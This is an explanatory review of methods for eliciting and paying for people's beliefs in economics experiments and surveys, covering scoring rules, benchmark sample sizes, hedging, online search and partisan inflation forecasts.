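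The odds of winning may explain the false answers. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80%, and says so, wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue. Saying 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%, which looks attractive and lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Saying 50% gives a 75% chance whichever urn it is, and some students said afterwards that they had done this. Measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who gave false answers.

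Danz and colleagues also removed the question and offered 162 people only the pairs of odds, with no guidance on which to choose. Most didn't pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the chance of red was 20%, half picked a pair that corresponded to an answer closer to 50%.

This matters most for comparisons between groups. The researchers repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of ranking first in an adding contest. Among students who didn't see the odds, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw them, the difference was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The men had held more extreme beliefs, so the pull toward the middle changed their answers more. If a cross-sample study paid predictors this way, errors in the gap they predicted between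 groups could likewise come from the payment rather than their beliefs.

Danz and colleagues instead suggest paying people for naming the most likely outcome or for a guess within a set range of the true figure, or asking only whether the chance is above a cutoff that matters for the study. These questions yield less detail, but participants can easily see why honesty pays. Hiding the odds also worked in the experiment, but the researchers dislike the idea because incentives are supposed to move people toward the truth.

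### Does the finding hold up?

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull toward the middle. This rules out a mistake in the analysis but adds no new participants.

Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a plan to have 140 people at a conference predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate. Half would see the details of the binarized rule. Only eight people took part, too few to settle the question. When Lehmann last updated the entry in November 2025, it listed no paper and no public data.

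The most substantial challenge comes from *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, in which Healy and Kagel had participants answer alone and also in pairs that had to agree on an answer by text chat. They searched the chats for people who knew the truth but decided to report something else, and found few. When asked the chance of drawing a red ball from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, 96.6% of individuals under the binarized rule correctly said 60%, compared with 91.7% under the price list and 92.1% when they weren't given details of the payment. When people got harder questions wrong, the chats suggested they were confused rather than misreporting on purpose.

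Healy and Kagel also tested a linear rule that pays most for an answer of 100 whenever the true chance is above 50. On the jar question, 89.8% of individuals still said 60%. The faulty rule distorted answers less than the theory predicts, perhaps because people dislike lying or don't study the payments closely enough to profit from it.

These results are a weak test of the pull toward the middle, though. The two simplest probability questions had answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little room for it. In Pittsburgh, too, false answers were least common at 50%. The way people answered also differed, with the Pittsburgh students clicking on a slider while the odds changed on the screen and the Ohio State participants typing a number. Healy and Kagel followed up with about 500 American adults online and concluded that the results depend on the interface. They ask readers not to say that the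 Pittsburgh paper fails to replicate, because they didn't copy it exactly.

Both teams' results support keeping the odds off the answer screen. Healy and Kagel would explain the price list once, in the instructions, and tell people that honesty pays best. Neither team tested guesses about what share of a group behaves a certain way, where the trade-off between two sets of odds doesn't appear in the same form. An interval bonus is the simplest choice for those guesses, but it elicits the most likely range, not the average.

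### When there is no behaviour to check

When researchers ask about something nobody can verify, such as what people consider acceptable, they can score an answer only against other people's answers.

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced the best-known version for social norms in 2013. Participants read about a situation, such as a dictator deciding how much of ten dollars to give away, and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the one most other participants gave. The study described earlier, in which 75 people rated generous and selfish choices, used the same principle.

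The best answer under this rule is the rating that a participant expects to be the most common. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expects 60% of the others to call it very inappropriate, should call it very inappropriate. This is an advantage for measuring a norm, because a norm depends on what people think others approve of, and the bonus gives them a reason not to report their own views instead. But the task can't show what anyone privately thinks. If all the participants privately approve of keeping the money, and each wrongly believes that the others disapprove, they will all give the same disapproving rating and collect the bonus.

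Agreement can also come from something other than a norm. Any rating earns the bonus if enough people choose it, so a group that settled on the top of the scale for every action would be paid as well as one that thought hard. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 schemes of this kind, gives an example from image labelling. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, and earns money for matching a partner's label, should type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. Paying for matches therefore rewards people for reporting common knowledge and discourages them from reporting what only a few know.

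Some schemes score people against a group's combined answer. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, people earn more the closer their group's median forecast is to the median forecast of a separate group, so they are making a cross-sample prediction. In a test with 1,284 people and ten forecasting questions, those who earned money for predicting the forecasts of proven experts were more accurate than those who were simply asked. But Lehmann points out that this test used experts as the benchmark. Participants may have assumed that the experts would be nearly right, in which case predicting their forecasts was much the same as predicting the truth. Two groups of ordinary people predicting each other might do worse.

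Drazen Prelec's 2004 Bayesian truth serum pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer's score is the natural log of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. Suppose 30% of people admit to stealing from an employer, and the mean predictions were 20% for yes and 75% for no. A yes scores ln(30/20) = 0.41, and a no scores ln(70/75) = −0.07. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

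The scheme relies on the pattern behind the false consensus effect. People who have stolen tend to think stealing is more common than other people do, so they should expect the average prediction to be too low and answering yes to score well. In Prelec's theory, answering honestly is then the best strategy in a large group, as long as everyone else is honest too. Participants would need to understand much of this reasoning for the payment to influence them, and Lehmann finds only sparse, weak evidence that such schemes make people more truthful. He advises against them wherever the researcher can check whether the answers are true.

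## How is such a survey run?

Researchers make many decisions between measuring the target group's choice and paying the predictors, and some of these decisions can change the results as much as the payment rule does.

### Measuring what the target group does

The target group has to make a choice that costs them something and that everyone in the group understands. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) used such a choice in the Gallup World Poll, which interviews representative samples around the world. Each of 50,339 people in 125 countries could take $100 or $70. If a participant and an anonymous partner from the same country both took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to a charity that fights global warming. The researchers had first tried a version with more than two options, but people in some countries found it hard to follow.

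A survey can have real stakes even if only a few participants are paid. In the 114 countries where payment was possible, participants knew that the researchers would draw one country at random and pay 10% of its participants. Each person's chance of being paid was 1 in 1,140, so giving up $30 cost 2.6 cents on average. It's hard to know whether people treat such a remote chance as real money. But countries where more people cooperated also had higher rates of blood donation and Covid vaccination, so the choices probably reflect something beyond the survey.

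### How many people the benchmark needs

The share of a sample that cooperates is only an estimate of the share in the population. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of people in the sample. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 people and 2.5 points with 400.

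Suppose a predictor knows that the true share is exactly 50% and earns a bonus for a guess within 3.5 points of the benchmark. This window is seven points wide, like the range that Exley and colleagues used. If the benchmark comes from a sample of 100 people, 3.5 points is 0.7 standard errors, so the predictor wins the bonus only about 52% of the time by guessing 50%. With 400 people, 3.5 points is 1.4 standard errors, and the predictor wins about 84% of the time.

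| People in the target sample | Standard error | Chance of the bonus for a guess of 50 | Chance of the bonus for a guess of 55 | Average measured miss for a guess of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 52% | 34% | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 84% | 27% | 2.0 points |
| 784 | 1.8 points | 95% | 20% | 1.4 points |

A predictor whose best guess is 50 has no reason to give a different answer when the sample is small, but a small sample reduces the advantage of knowing the right answer. With a sample of 100 people, someone whose guess is five points off wins about two-thirds as often as someone who is exactly right. With 784 people, they win about a fifth as often.

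The last column matters for the analysis because even a perfect predictor appears to be wrong by four points on average when the benchmark comes from 100 people. Recruiting more predictors doesn't remove this error, because they are all compared with the same benchmark. If the true cooperation rate is 50% but the 100 people happen to cooperate 45% of the time, everyone's signed error comes out five points too high.

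Gaps between groups are even harder to measure. With 100 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the measured gap is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. Two groups that behave identically would then appear to differ by more than seven points about a third of the time, making predictors who correctly expected no difference look wrong. Andre and colleagues' median country sample had 420 people, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for one country if half its people cooperate. Weighting the answers to match the population usually increases the standard error slightly.

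### Describing the choice to predictors

Predictors should know what the target group knew. In wage experiments for *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy* (2022), Imas, Jung and colleagues hired online workers and asked other people to predict how much work the workers had done. The predictors first tried the work themselves, finding a web link to a picture of an exotic flower in one experiment and dragging five sliders to set positions in another. They also learned the range of the results, for example that workers had provided between 0 and 30 links. Knowing the range gives people new to the task a sense of scale, but it may also pull their guesses toward the numbers they have just read.

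Another way to explain a choice to predictors is to have them make it themselves. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, had students play the second player's part in a game before guessing what others had done in that part. They also gave the options neutral labels, such as LEFT and RIGHT, because people can tell from "cooperate" and "defect" which one they ought to prefer. Choosing first can influence the guess, so Exley and colleagues put the two tasks in random order.

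Comprehension questions identify predictors who misunderstood the instructions. In the slider experiment, Imas and colleagues excluded the 178 of 1,165 predictors who failed these questions twice in a row, as planned in advance. This removes meaningless guesses, but the remaining 85% may be more attentive than the public. A study of what the public believes should therefore report how many people it excluded.

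### One version or both

When a study compares two treatments, each predictor can guess the results of both or of only one. Imas and colleagues tested whether this matters. The workers knew only their own rate of pay. Some predictors saw every rate and guessed the average output for each (joint prediction). Others saw a single rate and never learned that there were more (separate prediction).

| Change in the rate of pay | Actual change in output | Joint prediction | Separate prediction |
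|---|---|---|---|
| Flower links, from 2 to 10 cents each | +2.6 links | +8.4 | +1.9 |
| Sliders, from 1 to 5 cents per ten | −0.5 sliders | +8.9 | +1.8 |
| Sliders, from 5 to 10 cents per ten | −0.3 sliders | +10.4 | +2.8 |
| Typing, from 1 to 10 cents per 100 points | −48 points | +263 | +53 |
| Typing, same rates paid to the Red Cross | −70 points | +149 | −81 |

The four decreases in output were too small to distinguish from no change. People who saw every rate expected a large response each time, but people who saw only one rate were much more accurate. Seeing the other rate changed both guesses. In the flower task, people who saw both rates expected about 14 links at the low rate and 23 at the high rate, while people who saw only one expected 19 and 21.

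The researchers' explanation is that separate predictors, like the workers, see only one pay rate. A worker offered 2 cents a link doesn't feel underpaid compared with someone on 10 cents, because the worker doesn't know about the higher rate. A joint predictor sees both rates and assumes that the difference affects the work.

The same error can cost money. Imas and colleagues asked another group to act as managers and choose which of the three slider wages to offer, with higher wages reducing their profit. The lowest wage was the most profitable, but 55% chose the middle one. The managers made an average profit of $10.41, when they could have made $12.76.

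The payment in the flower experiment gave predictors almost no incentive to be accurate. The researchers drew five of the 1,196 predictors and paid each $100 minus the squared error divided by 2,000. The largest possible miss was 30 links, which would cost a winner only 45 cents. The same formula gives a stronger incentive in the typing task, where scores run into the thousands and a miss of 200 points costs a winner $20. Joint predictors also overestimated the response in the typing task and in the slider experiment, where an accurate guess earned 50 cents, so weak incentives don't explain the result.

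Joint prediction is still useful in some cases. Imas and colleagues expect joint predictors to be more accurate if the target group knows about the alternatives or has experience of them. Joint prediction also needs fewer people, which helps when the predictors are scarce experts, and it may be good enough for ranking treatments.

These experiments compared treatments, not groups of people, but the lesson probably also applies to guesses about women and men. Researchers can hide the comparison between the sexes by asking each predictor about only one sex, as Brañas-Garza and colleagues did, or by varying several characteristics at once, as Exley and colleagues did.

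### Collecting the guesses

The simplest answer format is a number from 0 to 100. Andre and colleagues asked how many out of 100 other people in the country would take the smaller amount, a question that requires no knowledge of percentages and works over the telephone. On a screen, researchers often use a slider. If the handle starts at 50, people who don't move it are recorded as predicting an even split, which shifts the average toward the middle. Hiding the handle until the first click avoids this.

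With bins, predictors divide 100 chances among ranges such as 0–20% and 21–40%. This takes longer but shows how sure they are. *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys* (Leemann, Traunmueller and Stoetzer, 2021) compared five ways of collecting such answers and found that a method Manski had proposed gave reliable results. Bins need a more complicated payment rule, and Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) found that complex methods don't consistently do better than simply asking people what they think.

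### Paying for one answer at random

Many researchers draw one question at random at the end and pay only for that one. They do this mainly to guard against hedging, in which participants use a guess to insure themselves against a bad result elsewhere in the study.

In an example adapted from Blanco and colleagues, two players each choose A or B, and each wins $10 if their choices match. Each player also earns $10 for correctly guessing the other's choice. Someone who chooses A and guesses that the partner will choose A gets either $20 or nothing. Someone who chooses A and guesses B gets $10 whatever the partner does. A player whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money will prefer the sure $10 unless she is at least about 71% certain that her partner will choose A, so she may guess B even when she believes A is more likely.

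Now suppose the experimenter pays for only one of the two tasks, drawn at random, and doubles the prize to $20. A player who thinks her partner has a 60% chance of choosing A expects to win 60% of the time if she both chooses and guesses A. If she chooses A but guesses B, she expects to win 60% of the time when the experimenter pays for the choice and 40% when he pays for the guess, or 50% overall. Hedging now lowers her chance of winning without reducing her risk.

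Blanco and colleagues tested whether people hedge in practice. Sixty students in London played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and guessed how many of the nine others in their session would cooperate as second player. A student who cooperated as first player could hedge against betrayal by guessing low. When the experimenters paid for both tasks, 16 of 30 students cooperated as first player, and they guessed 6.1 on average. When they paid for only one, 17 of 30 cooperated and guessed 6.2 on average. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards.

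The researchers then made hedging as obvious as possible. In Copenhagen, players chose X or Y and earned 16 or 14 units only if their partner chose the other letter. They could earn up to 15 more by guessing the partner's choice, so anyone who chose X and bet strongly on X was sure of at least 15. When both tasks counted towards earnings, 13 of 40 players combined a choice and a guess in this way, compared with 12 of 74 when only one counted. That difference is at the edge of statistical significance, but the questionnaires support it, since 15 of the 40 explained how hedging worked, compared with 2 of the 74.

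A few players found the trick so obvious that they expected everyone else to use it. They therefore chose Y and bet on X, hoping to win 29. Paying for both tasks had changed their choices even though they didn't hedge.

Some players still backed both outcomes when only one randomly drawn task was paid. Four of them said they wanted to be sure of having one winning task in the draw. They preferred a known 50% chance to relying on their own judgement of a stranger. Adding a paragraph to the instructions on why hedging was pointless made almost no difference.

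Blanco and colleagues also suggest asking predictors about the whole group rather than their own partner, because this weakens the link between the guess and the game. Using separate samples weakens it further, because predictors who haven't played have no choice of their own to hedge with their guesses.

Paying for only one answer needn't make people careless. Blanco and colleagues (2008), in an earlier version of the paper, cite a review of lottery experiments that found no significant loss when researchers paid for one task out of many. Experimenters can keep the average reward the same by raising the prize. In London, a unit was worth 50 pence when both tasks counted and £1 when only one did.

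### Moving into a national or world poll

A paid question is harder to ask in people's homes or over the telephone than in a laboratory. Andre and colleagues had to ask respondents for separate consent because the answer could lead to a payment, and 81% agreed. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as distrust of strangers offering money.

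Payment was impossible in 11 countries for legal or practical reasons, and two others prohibited it for minors. People in the 11 countries made the same choice hypothetically, so those benchmarks may overstate cooperation, as unpaid answers overstated donations in Brownback and colleagues' study.

To equalise the stakes, the researchers converted the amounts with purchasing power parity factors, which compare what money buys in different countries. If a bank gives 80 units of a currency for a dollar, but 30 units buy locally what a dollar buys in the United States, the $70 option becomes 2,100 units instead of 5,600. Without this step, the same choice would be worth far more in poorer countries, and researchers couldn't tell differences in generosity from differences in stakes. Predictors' bonuses need the same conversion if a study compares accuracy between countries.

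Professional translators translated the questions in several stages. The team tested them in Colombia, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Ukraine, asking people what they thought the key terms meant. Interviewers said "global warming" because people might confuse "climate change" with the changing seasons.

After the choice, interviewers asked for the guess about 100 other people. Andre and colleagues describe a payment only for the choice, so the guess appears to have been unpaid, although the benchmark for it was paid. Leaving the guess unpaid rules out hedging but gives people no financial reason to answer carefully.

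Commercial online panels are cheaper than a world poll, but in middle- and low-income countries their members roughly represent only internet users, according to Stantcheva's online appendix to *How to Run Surveys*. A researcher who measures a benchmark in a national sample and recruits predictors from such a panel is therefore drawing the two groups from different populations.

### Late payments and looked-up answers

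Predictors have to wait for their bonus when the events they are guessing about haven't happened yet. In a study that Stantcheva describes, Allcott and colleagues asked Americans to predict future Covid cases and promised ten randomly drawn respondents $100 minus a dollar for every percentage point they were off. The researchers then had only ten bonuses to pay once the results were in. Survey companies can also deliver a later bonus the same way as the regular reward, so predictors don't have to give their bank details to a stranger.

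Another solution is to score answers against a benchmark that already exists. In a survey about unemployment and inflation, respondents could earn 50 cents for an answer within 0.2 percentage points of the experts' average answer. They didn't have to wait for the economy to change, but the bonus rewarded them for guessing what experts thought, even if the experts were wrong.

Payment also gives online respondents a reason to search for the answer. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, tested this in experiments within a representative online survey. Respondents estimated average earnings for people with different qualifications and government spending on public schools. Some could earn about €0.33 if their estimates were more accurate than the median respondent's. Payment improved the spending estimates but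 not the earnings estimates, and the spending answers also clustered at particular figures. Results were very similar in another group that was offered no money but encouraged to use a search engine. This suggests that payment improved the estimates by leading people to look up the answer, not by making them think harder.

Participants will find it harder to look up the answer in a cross-sample prediction because nobody has published the other group's results yet. But if the question is about a standard dictator game, they can search for the average from earlier studies, which may be close enough to win the bonus. Researchers can set a short time limit, ask people afterwards whether they looked anything up, and check whether unusually many guesses match a published figure. They can also change the amounts or the rules of the game so that no published result fits.

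## Does paying people make their guesses more accurate?

Respondents who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to think hard, and some will type the first number that occurs to them. Others will misreport what they believe. Someone who has just kept all the money in a dictator game may claim that most people would do the same, to make the choice look normal. Survey researchers also worry about expressive responding, in which people use an answer to show loyalty or feeling. A Republican who expects 3% inflation under a Democratic president may say 10% to complain about the president. When accurate answers earn money, exaggerating like this lowers the respondent's expected earnings.

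But payment may do little to improve accuracy. Many people try to answer well without it, and effort can't supply knowledge they don't have, such as how Norwegians play the prisoner's dilemma. Payment rules also take time to explain, and the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment answered less truthfully when they saw exactly how their payment rule worked.

A more accurate guess may be less useful to the study. A researcher who wants to explain why someone defected needs to know what that person believed at the time, even if the belief was mistaken. If a bonus makes the person reconsider or look something up, their guess becomes more accurate but less like the belief that guided their choice.

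In their review of 81 papers, Bursztyn and Yang found no systematic link between payment and the size of errors, but those papers also differed in topic and participants. Experiments in which participants are randomly assigned to be paid or unpaid can isolate the effect of the money.

### Players and observers

In *The Effects of (Incentivized) Belief Elicitation in Public Goods Experiments* (2010), Gächter and Renner had people play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, players decided how much to contribute and estimated the other group members' average contribution. Some earned nothing for their estimates. Others earned a fixed sum if they were close enough, and less the further off they were. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha report in *Experimental methods* (2021), a review of ways to measure beliefs, that paid and unpaid players were about equally wrong in the first round, but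 the paid players' errors then shrank faster. So payment didn't help when players had no earlier rounds to go on, but it probably made them follow the others' play more closely after that.

Paying for estimates also raised contributions, whereas guessing first made players more selfish in Croson's experiment. Wilcox and Feltovich (2000) found no difference. Rutström and Wilcox (2009) found that asking for beliefs changed play in a repeated two-player game, but only in the early rounds and only for players with very lopsided payoffs. Charness and colleagues consider the question open and advise researchers to ask first for whatever matters most to their study.

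Wang (2011) tested the effect of payment on people who watched a game without playing it. As in her earlier study with Palfrey, they watched five recorded rounds between two players, then stated how likely a player was to make a given move in each of the next five. Some earned money under a quadratic rule and others earned nothing for accuracy. The unpaid observers stayed closer to 50%, and only the paid observers' predictions were reliably correlated with what the players did. That correlation was very weak, at 0.077, and accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in moves. Charness and colleagues also doubt that staying near 50% is a fault, since an observer who can't tell what a player will do should predict about 50%. The players in this kind of game gain by being unpredictable, so even a diligent observer may struggle to predict their moves.

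Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2014) compared unpaid questions with several payment rules, including the quadratic rule and versions of it that correct for risk attitudes. Participants played an ultimatum game with six possible offers. Proposers stated how likely the responder was to accept each offer, and responders stated how likely the proposer was to make each one. Average beliefs were very similar under every method, and accuracy did not differ significantly.

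The methods did differ in other ways. Some participants judged the chance that an offer would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. These two answers should add up to 100%, and the unpaid participants came closer to that. Paid proposers made offers that fitted their stated beliefs better, but those beliefs still predicted only about 30% of offers, compared with 17% for picking one of the six possible offers at random.

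Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) measured effort directly by asking people to estimate how much of a hidden wheel of fortune was blue and letting them spin it up to 20 times before answering. Unpaid participants spun the wheel about as often as those paid under a quadratic scoring rule, apart from a small difference in the early rounds, and gave almost identical estimates on average. In a quiet laboratory, people who have agreed to take part seem to try whether or not they are paid for accuracy.

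### Online workers in a hurry

People who answer surveys online for a living have more reason to rush. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, randomly assigned 470 Americans on Mechanical Turk to three groups. One group earned 20 cents for each of the survey's five parts, whatever they answered. The other two groups could win 40 cents per part, one under the binarized scoring rule and the other under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a participant's answer determines whether they get a bet on the event or a lottery ticket.

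The first part asked for probabilities that can be calculated, such as the chance of a particular result when rolling a die. The flat-fee group gave exactly the right answer 59.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% under the binarized rule and 53.6% under the Becker procedure. Their answers were off by an average of 11.3, 11.3 and 12.8 percentage points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

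A participant's skill with numbers mattered far more than payment. Among attentive people with a college degree, those who had done badly on a numeracy test gave right answers less often than those who had done well, by about 43 percentage points. Among people without a degree, the estimates imply that payment helped only the numerate ones. The binarized rule raised their rate of right answers by about ten points, to the level of people with degrees. For people without a degree who had done badly on the test, the rate stayed at roughly 35%.

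In later parts, participants judged how likely it was that another participant had correctly marked a statement as true or false, such as the claim that more Americans work in coal than in solar power. Payment made more difference here. When the other participant could be anyone, answers of exactly 50% were 14 percentage points less common under the binarized rule than under the flat fee. When the other participant was a Democrat or a Republican, they were eight to ten points less common. The binarized rule also made answers about eight or nine points more likely to be on the correct side of 50%, while the Becker procedure made no reliable difference to this. Burdea and Woon suggest that people have to work out a belief about such things, and that the bonus gives them a reason to make the effort.

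But the bonus didn't remove a bias in favour of one's own party. In all three groups, Democrats expected Republicans to know less than fellow Democrats did, and Republicans expected the reverse. Democrats were actually right 54% of the time and Republicans 52%, a difference that could easily be chance. Either the participants believed that their opponents were less well informed, or 40 cents was too little to make them admit otherwise.

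### Thinking harder or searching online

*Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* reports two payment experiments in a German survey of 3,696 respondents. Payment improved guesses about school spending but not about earnings. The experiments show how an improvement in accuracy can be misleading.

In the earnings experiment, respondents learned what people with an apprenticeship earn and guessed the monthly pay of people with no qualification (actual figure €1,400 after tax) and of university graduates (€2,750). The paid group took about 20 seconds longer but was no more accurate. The researchers conclude that laziness and self-serving bias don't distort unpaid answers. The bonus was a weak test of that, however, because respondents could earn it with any guess between €1,008 and €1,792 for people with no qualification, so someone who would have said €1,100 without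 payment had no financial reason to think again.

In the other experiment, participants guessed how much Germany spends per pupil each year in its public schools. The true figure was €7,400. Payment raised the share of guesses within the bonus range from 37% to 50%, and the share within 10% of the true figure from 3% to 7%. It also reduced the number of guesses under €100, which made up 16% of answers in the unpaid group. But 277 people in the paid group gave one of the figures that came up first in a Google search, compared with 50 in the unpaid group. These additional people make up about 12% of the paid group, which is enough to explain much of the improvement.

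A year later, the researchers told a random half of 4,046 new respondents that they could search the internet, but offered them no money. This raised the share of guesses within the same range by nine percentage points. In an earlier survey of 3,124 people, they had stressed to half the respondents how important an accurate answer was, and accuracy didn't improve. Two weeks after the main survey, people from the paid group were still more accurate with no money on offer, presumably because they remembered what they had found. That is a drawback for a study of what the public believes, because the survey had changed the beliefs it was supposed to measure.

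### The large effect on inflation forecasts

Recent work on inflation has found much larger effects. *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 Americans in September 2024 to forecast inflation over the following year, using questions modelled on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Half were not paid for the accuracy of this forecast, and the other half could earn up to $10 for it a year later. Each percentage point of error halved the payment, so someone who missed by two points would get $2.50. The researchers set the amounts so that expected earnings were about the same in both halves.

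The average forecast was 6.13% without payment and 2.73% with it, while professional forecasters expected 2.11%. Paid forecasts also varied less, with a standard deviation of 17 points instead of 24. The actual figure did not exist when the researchers were writing, so they compared the forecasts with the professionals'. Agreement with experts is strong but indirect evidence of accuracy.

Paid participants also seem to have worked harder. Those who earned money only for this forecast spent about a minute longer on the survey, and the share of people who gave a whole number fell from 91% to 77%. In a later round, Drobot and colleagues asked participants whether they had consulted any source, and 8% of the unpaid and 15% of the paid said yes. If those answers are honest, searching can't explain all of the fall in whole-number answers, which was twice as large as the rise in searching.

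Payment may well have narrowed the well-known gap between women's and men's inflation forecasts, but this experiment can't establish that it did. The researchers also conclude that payment closed the gap. Women who received a flat fee forecast inflation 7.0 points higher than men did (standard error 3.2), and women who were paid only for this forecast put it 2.8 points higher (standard error 2.3), which could be chance. The gap therefore shrank by 4.2 points, but the standard error of that change is about 4 points.

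### Complaining about the president

In a follow-up, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) compared that survey with a second round in March 2025, after a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president. About half of the original participants came back, and new recruits brought the second round to 1,017 people. The table shows the average inflation forecasts, in percent.

| | Unpaid | Paid |
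|---|---|---|
| **September 2024, Democratic president** | | |
| Democrats | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| Republicans | 7.26 | 2.37 |
| Gap between the parties | 5.12 | 2.21 |
| **March 2025, Republican president** | | |
| Democrats | 14.90 | 6.32 |
| Republicans | −1.59 | −0.55 |
| Gap between the parties | 16.49 | 6.87 |

Payment cut the gap between the parties' average forecasts by nearly 60% in both rounds. Rholes and Wabitsch prefer a measure that uses every forecast: how far, on average, one party's answers would have to move to match the other's. By this measure, payment cut the gap by 75% in the first round and 66% in the second.

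The researchers attribute most of the gap to cheap talk, which here means expressive responding. The timing supports this explanation. In September 2024, payment made Republicans' forecasts much less extreme and barely changed Democrats'. In March 2025, the reverse happened. Both times, payment had more effect on supporters of the party that had lost the presidency, who therefore had something to complain about.

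Carelessness could produce part of the same pattern. Someone who answers in five seconds may rely on a general feeling about the economy, which depends on who is president. The bonus would make this person think longer, and the forecast would become less partisan even though the quick answer was sincere. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the bonus rewards both honesty and care.

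Payment also reduces partisan gaps on other subjects, though by less. Rholes and Wabitsch report that when Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid people for correct answers on political topics such as climate change, gun sales and voter fraud, the gap between the parties shrank by a third.

### From a public statistic to other people's behaviour

Payment probably improves guesses about inflation more than guesses about how a group behaves, because inflation is a public statistic. Newspapers report the latest rate and the Federal Reserve publishes forecasts, so a participant who stops to think may remember a figure close to 2.5%. Someone asked what share of women split ten dollars equally has seen no such figure, so thinking harder means going over personal impressions again.

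The answer scale also affects how much payment helps. An inflation forecast can be any number, and a few people who answer 50% or 100% can raise the average by several points. Payment discourages such answers. In a cross-sample prediction, the guess must lie between 0 and 100 and the benchmark is often somewhere in the middle, so careless guesses distort the average less and payment has less error to correct. Drobot and colleagues also found differences between paid and unpaid forecasts among the ordinary answers, so limiting the scale wouldn't remove the whole effect.

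The experiments on games fit this reading. Paid players in Gächter and Renner's study guessed more accurately than unpaid ones only after seeing some rounds, and payment made Wang's observers only slightly more accurate. Paying people to predict a stranger's choices will probably improve accuracy much less than paying them to forecast inflation.

The effect of payment on partisan answers seems more likely to carry over to these predictions. People can use a guess about how many of their political opponents would steal a dollar to insult the other side, just as they can use a guess about inflation under its president. But the effect may not carry over, since Burdea and Woon's participants still rated the other party as less knowledgeable when paid for accuracy. Researchers could find out how much of such a judgement is an insult by paying a random half of the predictors for accuracy and comparing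 their guesses with the unpaid half's.

### Complicated rules and simple bonuses

Charness and colleagues looked for experiments in which a complex payment rule clearly beat unpaid questions and found two with credible statistics, Wang's and one by Massoni and colleagues (2014). In the second, people judged which of two circles contained more dots and said how confident they were. Many unpaid participants left their confidence at the default of 75%, and a version of the Becker procedure did better than no payment. But the participants had long training and 100 trials with feedback. The quadratic rule did worse than no payment, with answers clustered at 50% and 100%.

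They found no reliable evidence that complex payments systematically do better. For most experiments, they preferred unpaid questions to complex rules because unpaid questions are cheaper, quicker and easier to understand. But they expected a simple bonus for a guess that is right or nearly right to beat both, since it rewards effort without confusing anyone, though few studies had tested this. Their best evidence was Gächter and Renner's experiment and a comparison by Schlag and Tremewan (2021), in which participants guessed how many of 20 people would make a certain choice and won a prize if they were exactly right. These guesses were mostly no more accurate than those collected with the Becker procedure, but participants understood the task better. Under the Becker procedure, many gave 50%, especially those who scored low on a reasoning test.

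Burdea and Woon, in a version of their paper revised in January 2022, agreed with Charness and colleagues that complex rules add little when the question is easy or familiar. For unfamiliar questions, they disagreed and recommended the binarized rule because it produced fewer answers of 50%. They also questioned Charness and colleagues' ranking of the binarized rule as more complex than the Becker procedure. Their own participants rated the Becker procedure 3.6 on a five-point scale of difficulty, compared with 3.0 for the binarized rule and 2.4 for the flat fee. Their instructions contained no formula for the odds, which probably helped. Each rule still added about three minutes to a survey that took the flat-fee group 12 minutes.

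The inflation experiment is the kind of evidence Charness and colleagues had asked for. The rule that halves the bonus with each point of error had a large effect. The rule is easy to explain, but honest guessing under it is strictly guaranteed to be the best strategy only for people who don't mind risk. In a separate 2025 study, Drobot and colleagues found that simple rules produced more consistent inflation forecasts than theoretically sounder ones.

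How much a complex rule helps also depends on who is answering. Burfurd and Wilkening (2021) had people work out which of two buckets some balls had come from. The Becker procedure and unpaid questions produced equally accurate answers overall, but the procedure did better among people who reasoned well about probability. When the balls gave no information, the unpaid answers were more accurate, particularly among people with weaker reasoning skills. A complex rule might therefore help in a student sample but confuse people in a national one.

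### When payment is worth the cost

Payment is most useful when people have a reason to misreport, such as when they guess about political opponents or about behaviour they have just engaged in themselves and may want to excuse. It may not correct their answers completely, but without it researchers risk mistaking insults and excuses for beliefs.

If nobody has a motive to misreport, whether payment improves accuracy depends on what extra effort can achieve. Payment can help people learn from the evidence they are given, and it can stop them from answering 50% to avoid thinking. When the subject is familiar or the calculation is easy, most people will answer just as well for a flat fee. If the answer is online, paid guesses may reflect how well people search, so the researcher needs to choose a question with no published answer or leave the guess unpaid.

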